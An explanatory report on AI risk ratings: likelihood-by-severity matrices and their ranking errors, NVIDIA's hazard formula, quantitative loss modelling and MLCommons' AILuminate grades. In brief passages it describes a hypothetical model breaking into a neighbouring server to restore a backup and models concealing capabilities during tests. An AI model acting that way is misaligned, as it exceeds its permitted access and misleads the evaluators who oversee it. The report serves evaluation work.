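# Published Risk Ratings for AI Systems: What They Measure and How Far They Can Be Compared

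## What is an AI risk matrix, and who publishes one?

An AI risk matrix is a grid that assigns a level of risk, usually a word such as low, medium or high, to each combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Organisations used such grids for other dangers long before applying them to AI. Writers on AI also use the name for other published ratings, including tables of test scores, indices built from capability tests and letter grades for companies. Each briefly summarises evidence about a model or the company that built it. These ratings differ considerably in what they rate and in how much of the concept of risk they cover.

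### The basic terms

Suppose that a new model might help someone break into a company's network.

*Risk* is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The EU AI Act defines it this way (European Commission, *Article 3*), and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, uses nearly the same words. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, defines risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, keeps to the probability and severity of harm. A firm that follows ISO 31000 could therefore list the programming hours it loses by banning the model as a risk, while under Guide 51 it would consider only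 the harm a break-in might cause.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper that applies safety engineering to AI, describes a *hazard* as a potential source of harm. Here the hazard is a model that is good at finding weak points in networks and is within reach of someone who wants to break in. The term is harder to apply to AI than to a boiler. The paper raises the question of whether a badly specified goal is a hazard in any system, or only in a superintelligent one that is scheming against its makers.

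*Likelihood* is how probable the harm is in a stated period and setting. For example, someone could try to estimate the probability that at least one of a company's offices will suffer an intrusion this year that the attacker could not have managed without the model. "Someone could hack a company with this model" is too vague to estimate because it specifies neither the period nor the company. *Severity* is how bad the harm is if it occurs. A break-in could lead to anything from the theft of a few holiday photographs to the shutdown of a power grid. Rating schemes often describe severity in words. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix* to its guidance for Australian officials, for instance, has five bands from "insignificant" to "severe". For access to government services, the lowest band covers a brief inconvenience that prevents nobody from using them.

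A model's *capability* is the most a tester can get it to do, while its *propensity* is what it tends to do without being pushed. A model that writes a working exploit on request shows a capability. It shows a propensity if an engineer asks it to restore a lost backup and it breaks into a neighbouring server because that is the quickest way to the files. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary route to complying with parts of the AI Act, distinguishes between the two. A summary of the Code by the law firm BCLP gives offensive cyber skills as an example of a capability and misalignment with human intent as an example of a propensity.

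A *safeguard* is anything that reduces harmful use or behaviour, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests or limiting who gets access. A system's rating can depend on which safeguards are in place when it is rated. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the AI impact assessment tool* (2025) separates inherent risk, which assumes the standard controls are in place but no new ones, from residual risk, which remains after new controls are added. Two raters could therefore correctly give the network-intrusion model different levels if one rated it with its filters on and the other with them off.

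### From evidence to a rating

The publisher of a rating has to choose the risks and tests, run the tests, judge the outputs, combine the scores, set cut-offs and attach a label. Publishers could reasonably make different decisions at each step.

A publisher's choice of risks determines which harms are rated. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the UK government's main evaluator, now called the AI Security Institute, made that choice before it took its present name in February 2025. It prioritised the risks with the greatest potential for harm, favoured areas where government has special expertise and avoided duplicating others' work. Network intrusion easily meets these criteria, but many less dramatic harms do not. Their omission reflects the institute's remit rather than anything about the model.

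The publisher then has to choose a substitute for a real attack, since testers cannot simply turn the model loose on a real company. The test might be a set of questions about exploits, a "capture the flag" exercise in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system, days of manual probing by experts, or an uplift study, which compares how far people get with and without the model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that many such measures are imperfect because they are proxies for the risk. A test can also be too narrow. The AI Security Institute found that performance varied so much between areas of cyber security that a poor result in one was not enough to judge how much a model would help in the others.

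Evaluators must decide how much effort to put into getting a model's best performance, which they call *elicitation*. They call the software around the model during a test the *harness*, which includes its tools, memory, retries and scoring code. The AI Security Institute's elicitation methods include better prompts, adjusted settings, extra training, ways round the safeguards and added software tools. The institute conceded that it was still a long way from being able to claim that it could get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker might. It estimated that a light automated round would take a few days, while the deepest kind, with expert testers and perhaps an uplift study, would take several weeks. A publisher that gives a model one attempt with one plain prompt will probably report weaker hacking ability than one that spends a month on the test.

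The next step is to score the outputs. This is easy when the task is to find a hidden flag, because the model either found it or did not. If the task is to write advice on getting past a firewall, a human expert or a second AI model with a marking guide has to judge the answer. The publisher picks the judge and writes the guide, so it decides whether a sound but incomplete attack plan earns half marks or none. Staff at the AI Security Institute calibrate the automatic graders against scores from human experts.

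How a publisher combines the scores can change the result. Suppose the model solves 9 of 10 tasks on web applications and 1 of 10 on industrial control systems (invented numbers). The publisher could report the average, 50%, or the best category, 90%. The 90% would be more informative to an intruder who only wants to get in through the company's website.

A cut-off determines which band that figure falls into, such as whether 50% is medium or high. A cut-off is a *threshold* when crossing it triggers a stated response, such as stronger safeguards. The AI Security Institute set a goal of deciding in advance which test results would count as above each threshold, which removes the temptation to move the threshold after seeing the results.

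The label comes last, and it is the part that travels. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international meeting of scientists and officials, some developers report that their tests no longer rule out a "high" level of cyber risk. "High" there refers to what a model can do: automate an operation from end to end, or find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. It carries no estimate of how often anyone will do so or of what the damage would be. Compare the grid in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, an earlier page, where "high" is the result for a "possible" event with "major" consequences. (The same page calls the result of the grid the "severity" of the risk, and what this report calls severity it calls "consequence". Vocabulary in this field is loose.)

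A publisher can go through all seven steps without estimating how probable a break-in is. The steps don't include a risk model, which is an account of how a capability leads to real harm. The AI Security Institute says it cannot translate test results into assessments of risk without detailed risk modelling. To address this, the EU's Code, as CSET describes it, requires developers to use their test findings and risk modelling to estimate the probability and severity of each risk.

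### Four products that look alike

A risk matrix, in the strict sense, is a grid of likelihood by severity. The Australian Government's impact assessment tool contains one, and the Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Inherent risk assessment* sets out the steps officials follow to apply it. Officials rate a proposed use of AI, so the same model could be rated low for summarising public submissions and high for a job at the border. An officer in the agency that wants to use the system carries out the assessment, and another officer approves it.

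A results table has models along one side and risk domains along the other, with a test score in each cell. The Aymara matrix is an example. The word "matrix" can confuse readers here, because the cells don't show likelihood or severity. RiskRubric, which grades individual models, is similar.

Other publishers use capability tests to place a model at a level on a scale or give it an index number that readers can follow over time. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, publishes such an index. For the network-intrusion model, the capability part of that number would reflect how well the model attacks test systems.

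Scorecards of developers' practices rate companies. The best known is probably the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit. A firm's marks for its procedures don't show how capable its models are. A firm with excellent marks might still release a model that is very good at breaking into networks.

### Who publishes ratings, who pays and what they can see

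Government institutes, nonprofits, security vendors, standards consortia and AI developers all publish ratings. Arrangements vary within each group, but the usual pattern is roughly as follows.

| Publisher | Usual source of money | Usual access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Released models, and some unreleased ones by agreement with the developer |
| Nonprofit | Donations and grants | Released models or public documents, sometimes more by invitation |
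| Security vendor | Customers for testing and protection | The same interface that any paying customer gets |
| Standards consortium | Member organisations and sponsors | Released models, sometimes with help from members |
| Developer | Its own budget | Everything, including model weights and unreleased versions |

The raters with the most access to a model tend to be the least independent. A developer can test its model without safeguards months before release, but it also has the most to lose from a bad rating. The UK's AI Security Institute argues that outside testers have more legitimacy because they have no conflict of interest, particularly when they choose which risks to examine. But their access is often at the developer's discretion. The chairs who drafted the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that covers severe risks, remarked that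 the institute has no regulation to enforce, so its access to unreleased models depends on agreements with the companies.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the developers' view. The Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says its members engage outside assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". It also holds that outside assessments complement internal processes and do not replace them. That may well be right, since internal teams know their systems best, but it is also the position one would expect developers to prefer.

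Vendors that sell protection against attacks on AI models have a different incentive, because they gain customers when their public tables show that models are easy to attack. Their tables may still be accurate, but this incentive is a reason to want to see the test prompts and scoring rules as well as the ranking.

### What different readers want from a rating

A buyer must decide about one particular use of an AI system, often soon. iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* reported that the Australian state of New South Wales revised its framework for assessing AI projects to make assessments faster and more consistent. Assessments that had taken days might take under half an hour, and the process would set the level of oversight "automatically". For a company worried about its network, the ideal rating is short, current and specific to how its staff would use the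 model.

Regulators need something they can hold a developer to, so a letter grade with no reasoning behind it would be of little use to them, however convenient a buyer might find it. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories identify the severe risks from a model, analyse each one and determine whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, signatories add safeguards and repeat the process. They complete the full process at least once before the model reaches the EU market. They must also describe and justify the risk tiers they use.

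Developers mostly want to know whether a model has crossed one of their own thresholds and, if so, whether safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as a two-stage process, with capability assessed first and safeguards second. Ranking a model against its competitors does not settle either question, because the model ranked safest can still exceed a threshold if, for example, every model on the market can break into a corporate network.

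When the AI Security Institute set out its early lessons, it judged the science too young for independent tests to certify that a model is safe, although all three might like such a certificate.

### Two questions about comparability

People tend to use the word "comparable" without distinguishing between two questions, whether a second evaluator using the same method would get the same result and whether two different methods measure the same thing. Answering each question requires different evidence.

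The Frontier Model Forum reports that replicating a test often reveals subtle problems, such as errors in the original code, sensitivity to small changes in wording, biased scoring, or a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. Replication requires a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and marking guides, all of which outsiders often find hard to get. Tests with human participants are even harder to repeat. CSET cites a RAND study of planning for biological attacks in which differences in the participants' expertise affected their success more than access to a language model did. A second team with different volunteers could therefore have reached a different result without making a mistake.

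Whether two methods measure the same thing is a question of *validity*, which is how well a test measures what its users claim it measures. Repeating a test cannot show that it is valid. Two laboratories might get the same capture-the-flag score for a model even if the test measures only skill at puzzles, and the Frontier Model Forum wants reviewers to check for this possibility. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world risk.

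If two published ratings of the network-intrusion model disagree even though both evaluators followed the same written method, one of them made an error, the method left something unspecified, or chance played a part. Someone with enough access can find out which. If instead one evaluator counted captured flags and the other timed novices with and without the model's help, both ratings may be correct.

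## When does a likelihood-by-severity matrix rank risks wrongly?

A risk matrix ranks two risks wrongly when it gives the higher rating to the one with the smaller *expected loss*, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Some of these errors are unavoidable because each band on the axes covers a range of values. Such errors are most common when the worst harms are also the rarest.

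### Bands, numbers and colours

To build a matrix, an assessor divides likelihood and severity into bands and numbers the bands from lowest to highest. Each cell gets a score, often the product of its two band numbers. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* illustrates two other methods, which are adding the band numbers and multiplying the midpoints of the bands.

The assessor then colours the cells and decides which colours require action. According to JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, green usually means the risk is acceptable, yellow means monitor it and reduce it if possible, and red means it is unacceptable without mitigation. The magazine also reports that there is no scientific method for choosing the bands, so many practitioners follow their company's guidance.

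Here is a small matrix with three bands on each axis:

| Likelihood | Under $1M (1) | $1M to $100M (2) | Over $100M (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% (3) | 3, green | 6, yellow | 9, red |
| 10% to 50% (2) | 2, green | 4, yellow | 6, yellow |
| Under 10% (1) | 1, green | 2, green | 3, green |

Suppose a company faces risk A, a 9% chance of losing $90M, and risk B, a 51% chance of losing $1.1M. Multiplying likelihood by severity, A scores 1 × 2 = 2 (green) and B scores 3 × 2 = 6 (yellow), so the company works on B first. But A's expected loss is $8.1M, about 14 times B's $561,000. Someone who especially fears large losses would have even more reason to put A first.

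Both risks are in the middle severity band, so any scoring rule that gives higher likelihood a higher score ranks B above A, whatever numbers the matrix uses. Splitting that band at $10M does not correct the ranking, because A then scores 1 × 3 = 3 and B scores 3 × 2 = 6. Multiplying the midpoints of the new bands also leaves B ahead.

Risks in the same cell can differ more in expected loss than A and B do. An 11% chance of losing $2M has an expected loss of $220,000, while a 49% chance of losing $99M has an expected loss of about $48.5M. Both risks score 4, although the second expected loss is about 220 times the first. A company could cut the probability of the $99M loss from 49% to 11% without changing that risk's rating.

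Multiplying the band numbers is also a mistake in itself, as Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*. The numbers form an ordinal scale, which puts the bands in order but doesn't measure the distances between them, so their products have no meaning. For example, if the bands on both axes are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the cell for unlikely but very severe harms (1 × 3 = 3) ranks below the middle cell (2 × 2 = 4). Renumbering the bands 1, 2 and 5 keeps them in the same order, but the first cell now ranks above the middle one, 5 to 4, even though the risks haven't changed.

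### Cox's conditions for a sound matrix

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined how much a matrix can get right. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, works through his argument. Likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and the true size of a risk is their product. Cox then proposes three conditions that a matrix ought to meet:

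- *Weak consistency:* every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- *Betweenness:* a risk that grows in both likelihood and severity cannot jump from green to red without passing through another colour.
- *Consistent colouring:* risks of equal size get the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, so Cox requires it only for red and green.

These rule out most ways of colouring a grid, even though they sound undemanding. The reason is geometrical. With severity on the horizontal axis and likelihood on the vertical one, risks with the same expected loss lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because a more severe harm has the same expected loss only if it is less likely. The cells have horizontal and vertical edges, so these curves cut across them.

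If a red cell shared an edge with a green one, the curve of equal risk through the middle of that edge would have some green points above it and some red points below it. Some green risks would then be larger than some red ones, which breaks weak consistency. A red cell also can't be in the bottom row or the left-hand column, because the curve for a small enough risk passes through every cell there, including the green one in the corner, so some green risks would again be larger than some red ones. A sound matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

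If all three conditions hold, the left-hand column and bottom row must be entirely green, and the next column and row cannot contain any red. For a three-by-three matrix in three colours, the only possible colouring is the one in the table above. A four-by-four matrix also has only one, with four red cells in the top right corner. According to a review described by JPT, most of the papers examined used logically inconsistent colours, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

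Even the approved colouring depends on severity having a maximum, as it does on Cox's scale from 0 to 1. The table above has no maximum. A 9% chance of losing $1 billion is green, with an expected loss of $90M, while a 51% chance of losing $101M is red, with an expected loss of about $52M. Weak consistency holds in that table only if no loss can exceed $500M. This matters for AI because nobody can name a maximum for the harms that worry people most.

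A matrix that met Cox's conditions would still be imprecise. According to Cox, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Someone with no other information can only guess which of two risks with the same colour is larger. A yellow risk can also be smaller than a green one, as B is smaller than A.

The problem also arises under official standards. Krisper repeats an example from Cox that uses an American military standard, MIL-STD-882C. One tank spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the small spills count as negligible in severity, so they are rated medium risk, while the weekly spill is rated high. Yet the first tank spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

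### When a coin toss would do better

A matrix performs worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that the more severe harms are the less likely ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's example of a two-by-two matrix. A hazard is rated low if its likelihood and severity are both low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. Every hazard in the example lies on a straight line where likelihood equals a constant minus severity.

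If likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75 and the matrix divides both axes at 0.5, a hazard with severity 0.4 has likelihood 0.35. Its risk is 0.14, and the matrix rates it low. A hazard with severity 0.6 has likelihood 0.15 and a risk of 0.09, but the matrix rates it medium. In fact, every hazard rated medium has a smaller risk than every hazard rated low. Cox calls some matrices "worse than useless" because using them to decide which of two such hazards is worse would always give the wrong answer, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

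A matrix orders hazards fairly well when the most likely harms are also the most severe, so that the hazards run from the bottom left of the grid to the top right. Vatanpour and colleagues expect more severe harms to be less likely in many, if not most, of the situations in which people use matrices, partly because risk managers have already worked to make the most serious hazards rare.

They then tested this concern on twelve infections that a blood transfusion can transmit, using frequencies from Canadian reports covering 1987 to 1996 and assigning each infection a severity between 10 and 100,000. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, yet the matrix didn't rate any smaller risk above a larger one. Epstein-Barr virus, for example, had a calculated risk of 90 and a medium rating, while the risks in the low category ran from 0.003 to 3. The low category therefore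 covered a thousandfold range, which loses detail but doesn't put risks in the wrong order.

The researchers found a reversal only after generating extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. The matrix rated two of these points, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, as medium, but rated an actual infection with an observed risk of 3 as low. The researchers concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in their data.

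Their choice of scale probably helped. Each band was roughly ten times the one before, so adding band numbers is roughly equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. Two risks in one cell can still differ by a factor of nearly 100, and a risk that scores one point higher than another can be smaller. A risk that scores two or more points higher must be larger, provided every band has an upper limit. A matrix with tenfold bands therefore ranks risks much more reliably than the one in the table above, and it takes no longer to fill in.

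### Assessors disagree about the inputs

The errors so far arise even when every hazard is in the correct band, but people also disagree about which band a hazard belongs in. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) studied how assessors rated hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. Different assessors sometimes gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the ratings remained widely scattered even after long reflection and learning. Ball and Watt traced the disagreements to differences in worldview and belief that people seldom acknowledge, so more training might not resolve the disagreements.

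Vague wording makes this worse. Krisper gives an example from ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars. One band covers situations that occur a few times a year for most drivers, and the next covers those that occur once a month or more for an average driver. A situation that occurs eight times a year could go in either. The choice can lower the required safety level by one grade and, Krisper says, halve the work of developing the product.

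Assessors may also want a particular rating. Pickering's *Risk matrices* lists justifying a proposal and showing that a control has worked among the common uses of a matrix. An engineer who needs a rating to fall from yellow to green to get a project approved has an incentive to count eight times a year as "a few".

### NVIDIA's formula for AI hazards

The chip maker NVIDIA publishes a more elaborate scoring system that has the same weaknesses. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe it. They say that NVIDIA is not currently developing frontier models but that the method would apply to them. It gives each hazard a score between 1 and 64:

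Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The first bracket represents severity and the second represents what they call observability. The components take these values:

| Component | Possible scores |
|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 very low, 2 low, 3 medium, 4 high probability |
| Duration | 0.5 transient, 1 intermittent, 2 permanent |
| Speed of onset | 0.5 gradual, 1 rapid, 2 instantaneous |
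| Detectability | 0.5 easily detectable, 1 hard to detect, 2 latent fault |
| Predictability | 0.5 localised, 1 uniform, 2 random |

Simkin and colleagues do not explain where these values come from. For duration, the formula scores a permanent harm four times as high as a transient one, and it scores a high probability four times as high as a very low one. If "very low" meant one in a million and "high" meant one in ten, the true ratio would be 100,000. Simkin and colleagues argue that the exact size of each risk offers little insight and that its relative level across models and types of risk is far more valuable. That aim is reasonable, but it requires scores that at least rank the risks correctly.

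Multiplying the scores can easily rank hazards wrongly, for example by tying a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. A hazard with a very low probability that is permanent, instantaneous, latent and random scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. A hazard with a high probability that is transient and gradual, but just as hard to detect and predict, scores 4 × 1 × 4 = 16.

A larger problem is that the severity bracket leaves out the amount of harm. If an AI agent instantly and permanently deletes one person's holiday photographs, the severity is 2 + 2 = 4, the maximum. If it instantly shuts down a power grid for a day, the outage is transient and the severity is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. With everything else equal, the deletion scores 60% higher than the outage. Only the word "localised" comes close to measuring extent, and the formula counts it under predictability.

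Detectability is also a debatable factor. Krisper objects to a similar one in an older engineering method, asking whether a hazard is any less severe because someone can detect it. Early detection can limit the damage if someone is able and willing to respond. A company that notices an intruder within minutes, for instance, can disconnect its servers. But NVIDIA's example of a control for disinformation is a hidden watermark, which improves the detectability score even if nobody checks for it.

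That example, a template for recording a hazard, starts with a risk score of 49. No combination of the component values gives 49; the nearest possible scores are 48 and 64. The figure may be only a placeholder, but a reader could not learn the method from the example.

A reader also needs to know what score is too high. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review from the research group SaferAI, argues that developers should state the maximum risk they will accept, expressed as a probability and severity of harm, and justify their thresholds with risk modelling. NVIDIA's 64-point scale has no stated cut-off, and its points don't convert into a probability or an amount of harm.

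A preliminary assessment, not the formula, determines how much scrutiny a product gets. It rates the product from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and takes the highest of the three. A frontier model gets a 5, so an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, must approve a detailed assessment. Because the method takes the highest rating instead of multiplying, a low rating on one question can't offset a high rating on another. Engineers use the 64-point formula later to compare hazards and choose controls.

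### Estimating likelihood without a track record

Vatanpour and colleagues could look up how often blood donors carried each infection, but no such count exists for many harms from advanced AI. Stelling and colleagues contrast AI with older high-risk industries, which improved their safety practices by learning from accidents. Some AI harms could be irreversible or global, so assessors cannot wait for enough accidents to estimate a rate.

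A short record without incidents is weak evidence that an incident is unlikely. Suppose that a type of attack has not happened in the three years since the models that could assist it came out. If the true chance were 63% a year, three years without an attack would still occur about one time in twenty. The record is therefore too short to confidently rule out any of the three likelihood bands in the table above, including "over 50%".

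The risk an assessor is trying to measure also keeps changing. Developers release more capable models, attackers learn to use them and safeguards improve, so three years of data may describe a situation that no longer exists. Stelling and colleagues add that a model might conceal dangerous capabilities during tests. Ziosi and colleagues blame the pace of technical change for the lack of a stable scientific consensus about these systems, which makes it harder for an assessor to rely on expert agreement instead.

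Incident records help assess harms that are already common. Simkin and colleagues say that NVIDIA draws on several incident databases for its list of hazards, but that for frontier models it must also consider speculative risks that may not be present. Even for familiar harms, an assessor can't calculate a rate from an incident database alone, because it doesn't include the number of times nothing went wrong. Some evaluators use a test's attack success rate as the likelihood, although it leaves out how many people will try the attack.

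An assessor using a matrix still has to choose a likelihood band, and a band such as "under 10%" looks the same whether it is based on thousands of blood samples or on a guess.

### Why people keep using matrices

Matrices are quick, and people with different jobs can use them together. Talbot (2018), a practitioner who accepts that matrices have many limitations, says they bring some consistency to setting priorities, keep risk workshops on track and direct decision-makers to the most important risks. He also values the discussion they prompt, which he calls "sometimes more useful than the actual rating". If a security engineer puts an intrusion in the top likelihood band and a product manager puts it in the bottom one, they discover a disagreement they might otherwise have missed. A matrix also forces a team to say which risks matter less, which people are often reluctant to do.

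Vatanpour and colleagues accept some use of matrices, as long as the results inform decisions rather than determine them. They also ask users to consider whether likelihood and severity are negatively correlated in their field. Krisper, by contrast, recommends avoiding matrices altogether.

Much of the disagreement is about what a matrix is for. The benefits Talbot describes go mainly to the people doing the rating, who hear the arguments and know which ratings were guesses. Cox's objections concern the ranking the matrix produces. Readers of a published AI risk rating get that ranking with all its faults and little of the discussion that might have made up for them, so Cox's objections seem to me to matter more for published ratings.

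### Modelling the risk with numbers

The main alternative is to estimate the actual quantities. In the usual procedure, as Krisper describes it, experts give a plausible range for each input, and a computer combines thousands of random draws from those ranges into a curve that shows the probability of losing more than any given amount. The organisation compares this curve with the losses it is willing to accept.

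A simplified model of AI-assisted network intrusion, with invented numbers, shows how this works. It estimates the extra loss that companies in one industry suffer each year because attackers have a certain AI model. It multiplies the number of attempted intrusions by the increase in the success rate due to the AI model, and then by the loss from each success.

| Input | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
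|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted intrusions a year | 300 | 950 | 3,000 |
| Extra successes per 100 attempts | 0.3 | 0.95 | 3 |
| Loss per successful intrusion | $150,000 | $475,000 | $1.5M |

Experts might base the number of attempts on incident reports, the extra successes on an uplift study, and the losses on insurance claims. None of these sources is exact, so they give a range for each quantity. In this example, they believe the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low estimate and a 5% chance of being above the high one.

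Multiplying the three middle estimates gives about $4.3M a year. The low estimates give $135,000 and the high ones give $135M, but all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If they vary independently, and the logarithm of each follows a bell curve, the simulation gives a 90% range of roughly $0.6M to $31M. In that simulation, the yearly loss has about a 24% chance of exceeding $10M and about a 7% chance of exceeding $25M.

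The average across the draws is about $9M, twice the middle estimate, because occasional very large losses raise it. Someone who used only the middle estimates in the formula would miss half the expected loss.

The simulation assumes that its three inputs are independent, which probably makes the 90% range too narrow. If the model is better at hacking than the experts think, more attackers will probably use it and more of them will succeed. In the extreme case where all three inputs rise and fall together, the 90% range widens to the full thousandfold. A matrix makes similar assumptions without stating them, but a critic can find this one in the simulation, change it and run the simulation again.

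We can also use the model to estimate how much further research would reduce the uncertainty. If a perfect experiment measured the extra success rate exactly, the 90% range would shrink from a factor of about 54 to about 26. Much of the uncertainty would remain, because testing an AI model cannot show how many people will try to misuse it or how much each intrusion will cost.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at the University of Oxford, argues for such models on similar grounds. It says they help the public understand what risk a system poses, not just whether it has a harmful capability, and clarify whether a safeguard reduces the likelihood of harm or its severity. In the example above, blocking half of the attempts would halve the expected loss, and the developer could compare that saving with the cost of the safeguard.

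The group accepts that the error bars would be unacceptably large for some risks. For those, it recommends working systematically through scenarios or sources of harm, while still conveying the level of risk clearly. Whether error bars are too large depends on the decision. A range of $0.6M to $31M would be of little use to an insurer setting a premium, but it is enough to show that a safeguard costing $100M a year would almost certainly cost more than it saved.

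## What do scores based on harmful prompts measure?

Scores based on harmful prompts measure how often a model gives a forbidden answer when someone asks for one. The evaluator writes a standard that defines a forbidden answer, sends the model prompts that invite one, and has a judge count the forbidden answers. AILuminate grades that count against the results of other models, the Aymara matrix reports it as a percentage, and RiskRubric combines it with other evidence. These tests are popular because an evaluator can run the same prompts on dozens of models in a few days. In the estimate of intrusion losses above, such a test would help estimate only one of the three inputs, the success rate.

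### From 12,000 prompts to a violation rate

AILuminate is a family of benchmarks from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium. Its main safety test, described in *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), covers 12 categories of hazard. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Five are nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, defamation, hate, privacy and intellectual property. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice, depend on context. For example, some chatbots for adults produce sexual content by design.

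The official test has 1,000 prompts for each category. Outside suppliers wrote them, and MLCommons keeps them secret so that developers can't train a model to pass. Developers can practise on a separate set of the same size. Some prompts are written as if by a user who simply asks for something harmful, and others as if by a user who knows a little about how models refuse and might claim to be an AI safety researcher. None is written as if by an expert who adapts each prompt to the model's last answer. Each conversation also ends after one response, so the test can't detect a model that refuses at first but complies when the user keeps asking.

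The judge is an ensemble, a group of AI models that jointly decide whether a response breaks the standard. Three human raters labelled each response in a sample used to train it, and the majority decided the label. MLCommons keeps the make-up of the ensemble secret too, because a developer who had the judge could use it to filter a model's answers and get a perfect score.

The standard sometimes differs from most people's idea of harm. For medical, legal, financial and electoral questions, raters check whether the response gives advice and whether it includes a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is right. Tax advice, right or wrong, therefore passes with a disclaimer and fails without one.

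The result is a violation rate. Each category has the same number of prompts, so all hazards have equal weight in the overall rate. A model's rate rises by one percentage point whether it gives 120 responses that help someone make chemical weapons or gives tax advice 120 times without a disclaimer. The overall grade would not distinguish these two cases, though the grades MLCommons also publishes for each hazard would. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that their list of hazards "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm".

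### Grades that depend on other models

Only the top AILuminate grade has a fixed cut-off. The other four depend on how a model's violation rate compares with a reference rate. To set that rate, MLCommons considers small models that anyone can download, with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It finds the two with the lowest violation rates and uses the higher of their rates.

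The table shows the rules and what they would mean for two hypothetical reference rates.

| Grade | Rule | Reference of 4% | Reference of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Violation rate of 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference | Up to 2% | Up to 1.5% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | 2% to 6% | 1.5% to 4.5% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference | 6% to 12% | 4.5% to 9% |
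| Poor | At least 3 times the reference | 12% or more | 9% or more |

Suppose the two best small open models have violation rates of 3% and 4%, so the reference is 4%. A large commercial model with a rate of 5%, or 1.25 times the reference, gets a Good. Another company then releases a small open model with a rate of 2%. The best two rates are now 2% and 3%, so the reference falls to 3%. The commercial model's rate is now 1.67 times the reference, so it gets a Fair, even though its answers have not changed.

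The scale is deliberately relative because Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and raise the standard for everyone. It also means that MLCommons does not have to decide how many violations are acceptable, since any number would be hard to defend. However, a grade means little without its date and reference rate. A model's grade can fall from Good to Fair because the model got worse or because its competitors improved.

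The grades for individual hazards are also relative, because each hazard has its own reference rate. Suppose the reference rate is 1% for weapons and 20% for specialised advice. A model that gives forbidden answers to 2% of weapons prompts and 20% of advice prompts would get a Fair for weapons and a Good for advice, even though its rate for advice is ten times as high.

Mistakes by the judge also affect the grades, and Ghosh and colleagues consider them the largest source of error they have observed. They designed the judge to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many acceptable responses. They argue that the same bias affects the reference models, which substantially reduces its effect on the grades.

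It doesn't remove the effect, though. If the judge catches every real violation but also flags 2% of acceptable responses, a model with a true violation rate of 1.5% would appear to have a rate of about 3.5%, and a reference with a true rate of 4% would appear to have a rate of about 5.9%. The true ratio is 0.375, which is Very Good, but the measured ratio is 0.59, which is Good. False alarms pull every ratio towards 1 and so towards the middle grade. They also put Excellent out of reach, because a model that never broke the standard would get about 240 false violations in 12,000 responses, and Excellent allows 12.

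MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for 15 systems, all from 2024. Four are graded Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Gemma 2 9b, a small open model from Google, has a higher grade than OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, so the grades aren't a ranking of capability.

The list also shows that a safeguard can raise a model's grade. Mistral Large gets a Fair on its own and a Good with a filter on its outputs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field, lists the filtered version as Very Good instead, so anyone quoting a grade should check it against MLCommons' own page.

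### How jailbreaks change the results

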